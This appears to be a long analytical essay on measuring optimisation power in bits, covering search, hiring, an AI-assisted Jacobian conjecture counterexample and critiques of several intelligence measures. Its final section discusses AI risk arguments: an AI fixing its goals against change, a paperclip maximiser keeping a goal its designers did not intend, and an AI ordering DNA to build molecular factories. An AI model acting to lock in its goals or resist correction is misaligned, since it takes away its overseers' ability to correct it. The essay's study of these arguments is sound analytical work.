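Splitting the 20-bit target in half makes the search 512 times as fast, while splitting 2-bit parts into single bits saves no time. An uneven split helps much less. If one part has 19 bits and the other has 1, the search still takes about 524,000 tries, nearly all on the larger part. So when a problem has one step that nobody knows how to divide, that step largely determines how long the whole search takes.

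Each part must also stay correct while the searcher works on the others. Ashby describes a learner who can only just keep a car in the middle of the road, and who veers towards the pavement when she tries to change gear. Steering and changing gear become separate tasks only with practice. If setting one switch could upset another, the locksmith might have to search for both settings together.

Errors in checking the parts accumulate. Suppose each light always comes on for a right setting but also comes on for 5% of wrong ones. The setting the locksmith accepts for any one switch is right 95% of the time, but all 20 are right only 38% of the time. If the door reliably shows whether all 20 are right, she can start again whenever it stays shut. This raises the average to about 100 tries, still far fewer than a million.

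### Selecting people and training them

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied the same arithmetic to hiring in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021). Choosing someone with a test that half of all people pass is one bit of search. An employer who wants someone in the top 1/32 for writing needs five bits. She has to test about 2^k people to find one who meets requirements worth k bits.

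Wentworth points out that this limits selection. With about ten billion people in the world, an employer who tested all of them would get about 34 bits. If she uses 20 of those bits to find a one-in-a-million expert in developmental biology, she has 14 left for everything else, which is enough to require the top 1 in 128 in each of two other, unrelated skills.

Training doesn't have this limit, because a trainee keeps one skill while she learns the next. Teaching two independent skills takes the sum of the times for each, so training time grows in proportion to the number of skills, while the time needed for selection grows exponentially.

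Selection can still take less time than training when the list of skills is short. Suppose half of all people have each skill, the skills are independent, testing a person for the whole list takes one hour, and teaching a skill takes 100 hours. For five skills, the employer can expect to spend 32 hours on testing, or 500 on training someone who has none of them. For ten skills, the two times are almost equal, at 1,024 and 1,000 hours. For 20, selection takes about a million hours and training takes 2,000.

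Wentworth suggests this is one reason schools and companies mostly select. To train people systematically, they need a test of whether the training works, and they can use that test to select instead. He adds that few institutions know how to train well, so 100 hours per skill may be optimistic. A later review of his post proposes that an employer select for the qualities that are hard to teach and teach the rest. In the example, if five of the 20 skills were impossible to teach, she would need about 32 hours of testing and 1,500 of training.

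These figures assume the skills are independent. Wentworth acknowledges they aren't, but thinks the correlations are weak enough that the share of people with every skill on the list still falls exponentially as the list grows. He says the only exception would be if correlation increased rapidly with the length of the list.

The exception may be easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose abilities follow normal distributions and every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.5. The share of people who are above the median in all n skills is then exactly 1/(n + 1). For ten skills that is one person in 11, compared with one in 1,024 if the skills were independent, so the requirement amounts to about 3.5 bits instead of 10. Someone who is above the median in the first nine skills is probably strong in whatever the skills have in common, so she has a 91% chance of being above the median in the tenth.

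Real correlations may be much lower, especially between specialisms that each take years to learn, since time spent on one isn't available for another. Far fewer required skills are then enough to make the search long. In any case, an employer has to know how often the skills occur together to find the total number of bits. She can't just add up the bits for each skill.

### A counterexample that was easy to check

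In mathematics, it can take decades to find an answer that anyone can check in minutes. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible near each point, because inputs that are close enough together never give the same output. According to the conjecture, such a map must also have an inverse that works everywhere and is itself a polynomial map.

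In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place. The third of its three polynomials is

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

This is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at the second point, and it is also zero at the other two. The rest of the check is only a little longer. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 20 July 2026) verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle.

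The mathematician Terence Tao discusses the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He calls the check "extremely quick" but thinks that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map. Its polynomials have degree up to seven, so each can have 120 coefficients, or 360 for all three. The determinant could then have a degree as high as 18. For it to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients have to vanish, far more conditions than there are numbers to adjust. (Tao's post has 1,299, but his formula gives 1,329.)

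We can't convert this mismatch into bits because we have no baseline distribution. The coefficients can be any complex numbers, and nothing determines how likely each value would be without optimisation. The conditions aren't independent, and every reversible polynomial map meets them too. Yudkowsky accepts that we can't calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems.

Tao splits the problem into three requirements. The map must be reversible at close range, it must send different points to the same place, and its inputs must form ordinary three-dimensional space. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. A suitable scaling then makes the map reversible at close range. The last step is to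 choose a three-dimensional slice whose inputs form ordinary space. Apart from symmetries, there are only three kinds of slice to try, and one of them works.

Van den Essen (2026) reached essentially the same map by hand in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. He began by fixing one of the three polynomials as x + x²y + x³z. This has x as a factor, and no polynomial in a reversible map can be a product of simpler ones. So if he could find two other polynomials that made the determinant a nonzero constant, he would have a counterexample.

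He assumed that the partners had the form a + bz and c + dz, where a, b, c and d depend only on x and y. The determinant then has a term in z², a term in z and a term without z, and he dealt with them in that order. The z² term involves only b and d, so he could make it vanish without knowing a or c. The z term gave him the form of a and c except for three unknown numbers, which the last term determined. At each stage he made the simplest choice that looked likely to work.

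Van den Essen had advantages that a searcher in June 2026 would have lacked. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985, he knew that a counterexample existed, and a former student had pointed out that one of Alpöge's polynomials was a product. His derivation is good evidence that the target splits into parts, but it does not show how long finding the right split would take without those hints. It also does not explain how Fable found the map, which van den Essen says was not at all clear to him.

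Other counterexamples followed quickly once the first was known. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Shuhong Gao (2026) dates Alpöge's result to 19 July and Gallagher's infinite family of further examples to the next day. In August, Gao described a construction that gives counterexamples in every dimension above two.

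## Whether bits of optimisation measure capability

A score in bits measures how improbable an outcome would be without an optimiser. People arguing about AI usually want to know more, such as how capable a system is or how much it could change the world. Critics object that the score leaves out time and how good the outcome is, equates improbability with difficulty, and depends on a doubtful baseline.

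### The same search for ten minutes and ten years

The formula for optimisation power has no term for time. When Yudkowsky outlined the idea in *Optimization* (2008), a commenter pointed out that if we ignore tries, time and resources, the best method is usually exhaustive search. It checks every candidate, so it can't miss the best one.

A critic raised the objection again in 2012, when Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, asked in *How to measure optimisation power* whether anyone had a fully defined measure. Armstrong replied that the score already reflects limits on resources such as time, because it depends on what a system achieves. An AI that faces destruction in a year, and spends the year on an exhaustive search that produces nothing, scores zero. The critic conceded most of this but said that somebody still has to specify the limits, because an exhaustive search gets a different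 score if it runs for ten minutes than if it runs for ten years. Armstrong answered that the score applies to a whole system, including its code, hardware and available power, and fails only for someone who wants to score an algorithm by itself.

This makes the measure consistent. Suppose a program makes a thousand blind tries a second and keeps the best. By the formula in the previous section, it averages 20 bits after ten minutes and 39 bits after ten years. Armstrong treats the ten-minute and ten-year versions as two systems, each with its own score.

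But then the score at one budget does little to predict the score at a larger one. The locksmith with a light on each switch reached 20 bits in about 40 tries, and on a longer row of switches another 40 tries would bring her to 40 bits. A blind searcher with the same 20-bit score would gain only one more bit by doubling her tries.

On the whole-system view, hardware also counts as capability. A blind search on a million computers scores 20 bits more than the same search on one. Armstrong accepts this because he wants to know how powerful a system is. The economist Robin Hanson asked how intelligence then differs from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals.

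It isn't always clear where the system ends, either. A commenter on *Optimization* thought he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but could probably build only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this is one reason he speaks of optimisation processes instead of optimisers. Producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. Armstrong's reply is good enough if we want to know what an AI can do with its present tools. To predict what it could do with ten times the hardware, we would need its scores at several budgets.

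### Small targets that are easy to hit

Suppose a program receives two 1,000-bit numbers, x and z, and has to find the 1,000-bit number y for which x + y = z, ignoring any carry beyond the 1,000th bit. Only one of the 2^1000 possible answers is right, so finding it counts as 1,000 bits of optimisation. The program can find it by subtracting x from z, which takes about a thousand steps.

Finding the only solution to a logical formula with 1,000 true-or-false variables also scores 1,000 bits, but no known method is fast on every such formula. The commenter who raised this comparison in 2012 concluded that the measure ranks a pocket-calculator program equal to one that could solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check.

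Another example, from the comments on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), compares two tasks that each involve writing ten million bits. In the first, no two adjacent bits can be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must play as a pleasant song. Many more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though the task is harder.

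Yudkowsky replied that the alternating sequence looks easy because a short program for it comes to mind immediately. He said it would be harder to find than the song for someone submitting random sequences to a box that returns only "right" or "wrong". He prefers to describe a task's ease by how hard it is to find a program that searches well. His reply is correct about blind search, but a capable agent rarely searches blindly. The number of bits therefore sets an upper limit on how many tries a task needs, and a capable agent can need far fewer.

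Changing the number of bad alternatives can also change the score without changing the task. Suppose an agent wants to print the smallest number it can, and prints 0. The agent scores 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits, and 66 bits if it has room for twenty.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits of optimisation, though both are equally easy to press.

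The scores depend on whether the baseline includes the buttons. If it does, and someone who isn't optimising would press one at random, the best world has a probability of one half and scores one bit. The taco is the worse of the two outcomes, so it scores zero. Almost all the improbability is then in such a button existing, and whoever built it gets the credit for that. This removes the absurd score, but only because we chose a baseline to suit the case.

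*What is optimization power, formally?* criticises the whole debate for ignoring computational complexity, the established theory of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. That theory does separate subtraction from satisfiability, but it grades families of problems and can't easily grade one outcome, because for any single formula there is a fast program that prints the solution. Armstrong concluded in that discussion that optimisation power is a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", if people don't take it too literally.

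### What would have happened otherwise

To compute a score, we have to describe the world without the optimiser. Alex Altair, who studies the theory of optimisation, asked in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) what that means. We could remove the optimiser's matter, leave it in place but inactive, or suppose that the optimiser never existed.

One commenter suggested setting the baseline by replacing the optimiser's output with random noise. For an AI that acts only through a network connection, this baseline would treat every possible signal as equally likely. One advantage is that a person with paralysed muscles doesn't score lower for being unable to raise her arm, since random nerve signals wouldn't raise it either.

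Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. A car with random controls lurches and hits things, while a car that nobody controls sits still. If one random sequence of controls in a thousand avoids a collision, a parked car would score about 10 bits for avoiding collisions. He also doubted that we can say what the "output" of natural selection or a forest fire is.

Another worry is that if optimisation power is surprise, someone who can predict an optimiser perfectly is never surprised by it, so a programmer who writes an optimiser might have to conclude that it isn't one. When a commenter raised this in 2023, Altair replied that the score depends on the baseline, which leaves the optimiser out, and not on what the observer actually expects. By that rule, an open safe still scores 19.9 bits for someone who knows exactly how the locksmith will open it.

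This meets the objection but is difficult for the observer to apply. If she expects the safe to be open by noon, she must drop that expectation and keep her other beliefs about the safe, so she has to know which of her beliefs depend on the locksmith. The measure is therefore more useful for scoring an optimiser she has already identified than for discovering one.

A doubtful baseline matters less when two agents want the same thing and each reaches one definite outcome, because the better outcome never scores lower under any baseline. But when scores are averaged over several possible outcomes, the baseline can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent always gets the second best of eight outcomes, and another gets the best half the time and the worst otherwise. If all eight outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, the agents average 2 bits and 1.5 bits respectively. If the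 best outcome has a baseline probability of 1/1024, and the best two together have 1/4, they average 2 bits and 5 bits.

### How much better the outcome is

Armstrong originally objected that bits of optimisation measure how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. We need not fear an AI whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than a human one but is only slightly better.

Several commenters saw this as a strength of the measure. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. The gain is small because the task has little room for improvement, not because the optimiser is at fault. But someone who wants to know what an AI could do to the world needs to know how much room the task has, as well as the number of bits.

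The natural remedy is to use a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles meet certain conditions, it acts as if it were maximising the average of such numbers. But the numbers have no natural unit or zero. Multiplying them all by 5 or adding 3 to each leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so it shouldn't change a good measure of optimisation either.

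Altair considered the rate at which expected utility rises. He wanted constant optimisation power to produce exponential growth, so he divided this rate by the size of the expected utility. The resulting score depends on where the utility scale has its zero. A rise from 10 to 11 is 10%, but if we add 90 to every utility, the same rise is from 100 to 101, or 1%.

Another approach, based on work by John Wentworth, turns utilities into probabilities so that each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that an action's extra bits then equal its extra units of expected utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits.

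The same post discusses a score that measures every utility relative to the worst outcome. Under the baseline, some share of the expected utility above the worst outcome comes from outcomes at least as good as x. The score of x is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. Changing the unit or the zero point of the utility scale doesn't affect the share.

If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 8 and 10, the best provides 10/18 of the total, so it scores 0.85 bits. The second best scores zero because it and the best together provide the whole total, and it would still score zero if it were worth 9.99. This defeats the purpose of giving a second-best outcome more credit when it is nearly as good as the best.

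The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Suppose we add a fourth outcome worth minus a million, with zero probability. The other three are now almost equally far above the worst, so the best scores 1.58 bits and the second best 0.58, the same as in Yudkowsky's original measure. (The post describes the score as falling towards zero in such cases, but by the formula it rises.)

### Seven conditions

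Later in 2023, the same researchers set out the conditions they wanted a measure to meet. Let P₀ be the probabilities of the outcomes without an action and P₁ the probabilities with it. The table lists the conditions and whether two measures meet them. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed the second measure.

| Condition | What it requires | Yudkowsky | Garrabrant |
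|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly | No | Yes |
| Invariance under scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance under translation | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action that leaves expected utility the same scores zero | No | Yes |
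| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score | No | Yes |
| Convex-linearity | Choosing between two actions at random scores the weighted average of their scores | Yes | No |
| Interesting and not weird | The measure offers new insight and doesn't behave absurdly | Open to interpretation | Apparently |

The first six conditions can all hold together, but only if the measure is expected utility on a different scale. By convex-linearity, an action's score is the probability-weighted average of the scores of its possible outcomes, so the outcome scores act as a utility function. By strict monotonicity, this function ranks all gambles as the original utility function does, so it can differ from the original only in its unit and zero. The fourth condition then sets the zero at the baseline's expected utility.

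One measure of this kind is the rise in expected utility divided by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. It meets the first six conditions unless all outcomes are equally good, but it offers no insight that expected utility doesn't. The researchers regard their result as moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven. The result can't be a strict proof, because the seventh condition is informal and a cleverer choice of unit might still turn out to be interesting.

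Yudkowsky's measure is not strictly monotonic in expected utility. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the outcome worth 3 has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. Tossing a coin between the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

Altair wouldn't count this as a defect. He thinks optimisation involves only a ranking of outcomes, since natural selection moves up a ranking without comparing gambles. Agents need utilities because they have to choose between uncertain results. But the AI systems people worry about are agents in this sense, so the gap matters for them.

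Garrabrant's proposal gives up convex-linearity. It asks how far an action had to disturb the world to do this well, and gives no credit for disturbance that wasn't needed. If an action raises expected utility, its score is the smallest value of

D(P₀ ‖ P′)

over all distributions P′ with at least as much expected utility as P₁. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in best-of-n selection. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss.

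Suppose success has a baseline probability of 50%. Raising it to 75% scores 0.21 bits, and raising it to 99% scores 2.3 bits. Certain success scores infinity, because the divergence is infinite when an outcome that is possible under P₀ has zero probability under P′. If we swapped P₀ and P′, certain success would score one bit, as it does in Yudkowsky's measure. Under either version, we can score an action but can no longer say how many bits a particular outcome scores.

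### Dividing by the resources

None of these conditions includes time. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He wanted a measure that would rank human engineers above natural selection, which produced astonishing designs but took billions of years to do so.

Hanson replied that dividing the bits by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was "handwaving". Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but Yudkowsky thought the second mind was probably better designed. Doubling the steps would take a blind searcher only from 40 bits to 41, so a mind that reaches 80 is doing something much cleverer. We would expect doubling the steps to double the bits only on a task that splits neatly into parts.

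Measuring intelligence by this ratio also favours giving up early, because a blind searcher scores highest when she takes the first option she finds. A single random draw averages 1.44 bits per try, the best of two averages 1.08, and the best of a thousand averages about 0.01.

Comparing programs by bits per unit of resource also requires choosing which resource to divide by. Suppose two programs both reach 20 bits, one in an hour with 100 gigabytes of memory and the other in ten hours with 1 gigabyte. The first achieves ten times as many bits per hour, but the second achieves a hundred times as many per gigabyte and ten times as many per gigabyte-hour. Market prices could put time and memory on one scale, but Yudkowsky pointed out that this leaves the valuation to whoever trades in the market. A commenter added that something is a resource only if it has other uses, so what counts as a resource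 depends on the agent's goals.

Altair's later proposal, in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, divides the bits only by time. In physics, power is energy per unit of time, so he suggests reserving "optimisation power" for bits per unit of time. *Optimization*, a glossary by the research group Dovetail, uses the term the same way. We can then track how fast an agent is gaining at each moment. But Altair notes that an agent may accept worse states for a while to reach better ones later, as an investor does. Its power is negative during that period, even if it ends far ahead.

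We can avoid choosing a stopping time by fixing the goal instead. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define search efficiency as

log₁₀(cost of a random search / cost to the agent),

where both costs are averages for reaching the same goal. A blind searcher scores zero however long she works. They estimate that even simple organisms, such as amoebae following a chemical trail and flatworms regrowing their heads, search between two hundred and 10^21 times as efficiently as chance. They warn that the result is only as good as the random search it uses for comparison. It doesn't solve the problem of easy tasks, either. If a random try costs as much as one step of subtraction, a program that subtracts 1,000-bit numbers scores about 298, far above any flatworm.

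### Many environments and random programs

A score on one task can't show whether an agent would do well on others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence by an agent's performance across every environment that a computer program can generate. In symbols, the score is

Σ 2^(−L(μ)) × V(μ),

where L(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates environment μ, and V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect there. Simple environments therefore count for most. A program that can only subtract does badly in almost all of them.

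The score can't be computed exactly, and its weights depend on the programming language. It also ignores how much computation the agent needs before each action, so the old objection about exhaustive search applies here too. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) deals with this by setting time limits and giving a default action to any agent that hasn't produced one in time. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) develops another way of including time, which Bill Hibbard suggested in 2011. Agents compete at predicting sequences, and an agent ranks higher if it can defeat opponents whose running times grow faster.

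Another weakness of Legg and Hutter's average is that it counts only the reward the environment provides. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* points out that it would be a mistake to call an AI stupid for making few staples when it wants paperclips. The post suggests measuring how well an agent secures things useful for almost any goal, such as energy. This avoids the mistake, but an agent whose goal needs few resources would still look less intelligent than it is.

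Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, compares an agent with random policies instead of random outcomes. A *policy* is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. She pictures a policy as a program written at random, which becomes half as likely with each extra bit of complexity. An agent's score is then roughly

(complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well) − (complexity of the goal and of the agent's assumptions).

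Without the subtraction, we could explain any behaviour, however pointless, by inventing a goal of behaving in exactly that way. If we fix the goal and the assumptions, the score is Yudkowsky's measure with policies in place of outcomes.

In one version, complexity includes the logarithm of the running time as well as the program's length. Checking every setting of n bits then adds about n bits to the complexity, as writing n bits into the program would. This version distinguishes the two earlier problems. An agent that can subtract any two 1,000-bit numbers scores very little, since a short, quick program does the same. An agent that can solve every formula with 1,000 variables could score up to about 1,000 bits, unless there is a much faster method than checking every setting. If complexity meant only program length, both agents would score low, because a program that checks every setting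 is also short.

Kosoy's measure therefore gives the best answer to the objection about difficulty. But using it requires finding the simplest policy that does as well, and nobody knows how to do that for a real AI system.

### A fast program and a thorough one

Suppose two programs work on the same problem. The fast one makes a thousand blind tries a second and keeps the best result. The thorough one analyses the problem and settles one part of it every two minutes, and each settled part adds one bit of optimisation.

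| Time | Fast program, total bits | Thorough program, total bits | Fast program, bits gained per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 16.7 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 10 minutes | 20.0 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 1 hour | 22.6 | 30 | 0.024 |
| 10 hours | 25.9 | 300 | 0.0024 |

The fast program is ahead for the first 45 minutes by Yudkowsky's original measure, and the thorough one is ahead from then on. Dividing by time doesn't change which program is ahead if both run equally long. But if we stop the fast program after a minute and the thorough one after ten hours, the fast one gets 16.7 bits per minute and the thorough one 0.5, even though the thorough program has found a far better solution. If we also divide by the number of processors, and the fast program needs a thousand while the thorough one needs only one, the thorough program already has the better ratio at ten minutes, with 0.5 bits per processor-minute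 against 0.002.

By Altair's measure, the rate at a given moment, the thorough program takes the lead much earlier. It always gains half a bit per minute, and the fast program's rate drops below that after about three minutes. For the next 42 minutes, the thorough program has more power in Altair's sense but a worse solution.

Under Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure, which program ranks higher depends on the goal. Suppose the measure compares running times, and random search runs as quickly as the fast program. The fast program then always scores zero. To reach 20 bits, the thorough program takes 40 minutes and random search takes 17 on average, so the thorough program scores −0.36. To reach 30 bits, the thorough program takes an hour and random search takes 12 days on average, so the thorough program scores 2.5.

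Legg and Hutter's average sets no deadline, so both programs eventually reach either goal and score the same. With time limits like those of Orseau and Ring, which program scores higher depends on the mix of environments. If an environment rewards a 10-bit solution within ten minutes, the fast program succeeds and the thorough one fails. If it rewards a 30-bit solution within two hours, the thorough program succeeds and the fast one has less than a 1% chance.

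Kosoy's measure can change the size of the gap between the two programs, but it can't reverse their order at a given budget, because any policy that does at least as well as the better program also does at least as well as the worse one. The thorough program therefore can't score higher before it has the better solution, at about 45 minutes.

Hanson proposed using a production function, which gives a system's output for each combination of inputs, instead of dividing by resources. For these two programs, that means keeping the whole table rather than reducing it to one number. Yudkowsky came close to this view when he said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Neither program ranks above the other here, because each does better at some budgets.

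A user who doesn't know her deadline could run both programs on one computer, giving each half the time, and take the better result. She would have 19 bits after ten minutes, compared with 20 from the fast program alone, and 150 after ten hours, compared with 300 from the thorough program alone. After one hour she would have 21.6 bits, fewer than either program would reach alone.

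## Arguments about advanced AI that rest on the link between time and success

An agent can get more time to pursue a goal by never giving it up, by thinking faster, or by building a more capable version of itself. Each is the basis of an argument that advanced AI will be very powerful, but each argument requires premises beyond the claim that extra time helps.

### Keeping one goal

In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked why so much writing on AI risk assumes that an advanced AI will have a single final goal that nothing inside it can change. Human goals change over time, and people often welcome this, yet humans became far more capable than other apes. Nostalgebraist accepted that an AI with a fixed goal would protect that goal, but asked why an AI would have one. An AI without a fixed goal might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are.

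Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that an AI's goals probably start out unstable. Training, or changes the AI makes to itself, then stabilise them, because stable optimisers tend to be better at steering the future. Someone else doubted this, and got the reply that it is true in the same way that having more time to pursue a goal makes success more likely. Written out in full, the argument is:

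1. An agent that keeps its goal has longer to pursue it than one whose goal changes.
2. The longer an agent pursues a goal, the more likely it is to reach it.
3. So stable agents influence the future more than equally capable unstable ones.
4. Whatever an unstable agent wants today, it would get more of it by fixing that goal in place.
5. So capable agents tend to become stable.

Premise 2 holds for F as long as the agent searches in the same way throughout. But premise 3 is about influence, which depends on everything an agent achieves. Suppose an agent has 100 hours and a constant 1% chance each hour of reaching its current goal. If it keeps one goal, its chance of success is 63%. If it changes goals every ten hours, it has only a 9.6% chance of reaching each one, but it reaches 0.96 goals on average. The unstable agent reaches more goals on average, partly because the stable one has nothing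 left to do once it succeeds.

The comparison with extra time works much better when every goal has a slow start. If no goal can be reached in the first 20 hours of work on it, the stable agent still has a 55% chance of success, while the unstable one never reaches a goal.

It also works when the goals conflict. Bensinger's example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. If Alice keeps turning a switch on and the werewolf keeps turning it off, both waste effort and would gain from agreeing on a compromise and sticking to it. But if Alice wants a tidy garden and the werewolf wants to hunt deer in the woods, they have much less to fight over.

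Stable goals matter less when work on one goal carries over to the next. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and an agent spends the first 90 earning money and learning skills that would be useful for any project. If it switches goals in hour 80, it loses nothing. This weakens premise 3, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who worries about AI because, as another participant in the discussion pointed out, an agent whose goals keep shifting still has reason to gather resources.

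A fixed goal is a disadvantage when it was wrong from the start. Suppose the agent with 100 hours works for a client, and there is a 60% chance that it understood her instructions. If it never questions them, its chance of giving her what she wants is 60% of 63%, or 38%. If it spends 20 hours finding out exactly what she wants and the other 80 working on that, its chance rises to 55%.

The person who compared stability with extra time thought that an agent could easily limit such mistakes if it understood what it wanted, or knew how poorly it understood it. That is true of an agent whose goal is to satisfy the client, since checking her instructions is part of pursuing the goal. But an AI that wants paperclips for their own sake may understand its goal perfectly even if its designers wanted something else. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*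 (2021) explains that if someone urged such an AI to protect ecosystems instead, it would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would normally keep the goal it has. The AI would then use the extra time to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, which does harm from their point of view.

A paperclip maximiser can have reasons to change its goal if others react to what it wants. The same paper describes a more powerful AI that kidnaps the maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If refusing would lead to fewer paperclips than obeying, the maximiser should obey. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists goal preservation among the aims that agents with very different final goals are likely to share, but notes that an agent may want to alter its goals so that it always honours contracts.

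A changing world can also require new goals. Another participant argued that a learning system acquires values that suit the situations it has encountered, and these may give no guidance in a new one. For example, someone with rules against stealing and killing needs another value to choose between charities. Adding one can serve her existing values, as long as it doesn't override them elsewhere.

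Premise 4 is persuasive for an agent that can rewrite itself and foresees that its goals will change. Bensinger points out that such an agent can want a stable goal without already having one. At every moment it would favour fixing some goal, though its later self would disagree about which one. But this argument gives little indication of how strong the tendency is. A critic replied that, by the same reasoning, people would automatically become strategic, which they don't, and that what an AI system learns has always depended heavily on its training data. If so, training could outweigh the tendency to fix a goal.

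### Thinking faster

A program runs faster on better hardware, so an AI might one day get through a year of thought in a few hours. The argument from speed is short:

1. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a person's can think for a thousand hours while a person thinks for one.
2. More time to think makes success more likely, whatever the goal.
3. So the fast mind is more likely to reach any goal by any deadline.

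The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, estimates that today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed. Since they don't rest, he expects an automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. (A week has 168 hours, so this assumes that the human works for about 34 of them.)

For a proof or a computer program, the fast mind really does have more time, because further steps of thought can finish the job. Premise 2 still needs the conditions that apply to any search, such as the ability to recognise a good answer. But most projects also involve waiting. If waiting takes up a share w of a project and the rest is thinking, a mind that thinks k times as fast finishes the project

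1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Overall gain from thinking 10 times as fast | Overall gain from thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, a mind that runs a thousand times as fast finishes only slightly sooner than one that runs ten times as fast.

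The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but good thinking can reduce it. Suppose one of 1,024 barrels is contaminated and a laboratory test takes a week. We could test a mixture from half the barrels, then a mixture from half of those still under suspicion, and so on, and find the bad barrel in ten weeks. Or we could give each barrel a ten-digit binary number and, for each digit, mix samples from all the barrels that have a 1 in that place. If we test all ten mixtures at once, the pattern of results gives the number of the bad barrel. This takes one week if the test still works on diluted samples. But we can't find the barrel before the first results come back, however long we think.

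In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. To a mind a thousand times as fast as ours, 72 hours would be like eight years. If the AI's first design works, the wait hardly matters, and its own factories may shorten later waits. If it needs 50 rounds of testing because each failure reveals something it couldn't have predicted, the orders alone take 150 days. So the dispute is mainly about how much a very capable mind could predict without testing. A 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, argues that AI is strongest where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, and weaker on problems such as cancer, where results come slowly.

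Other people's decisions also take time. If a planning committee meets once a month, a fast mind can prepare a better case or look for a site that needs no permission, but it can't think its way to an earlier meeting. Speed doesn't help either when information is missing altogether. If a locksmith's papers contain no trace of the code, she will learn nothing about it by spending another thousand hours at her desk.

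Speed can still be decisive against a slower rival. If two companies both need a three-day test, and one designs it in an hour while the other takes a month, the first will have its results before the second begins testing. Even a modest saving in total time is enough when only the first to finish gets anything.

### Cognition that improves cognition

I. J. Good, who published the theorem on free information, also argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". The argument has this form:

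1. A capable AI can work on improving AI.
2. The improved AI is better at finding the next improvement.
3. Each round of improvement leads to at least as large an improvement in the next.
4. So capability compounds until it reaches some limit far above the human level.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 3. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above one, and dies out if k is below one. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear after a delay. With the same k but no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it returns.

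He then describes a "fizzle", in which k is below one. If w units of mental work improve an AI by only log(w), and the AI adds that gain to its work, the next result is log(w + log(w)). With a million units of work and logarithms to base 2, the first result is about 19.93. Adding 20 more units of work raises the result by about 0.00003.

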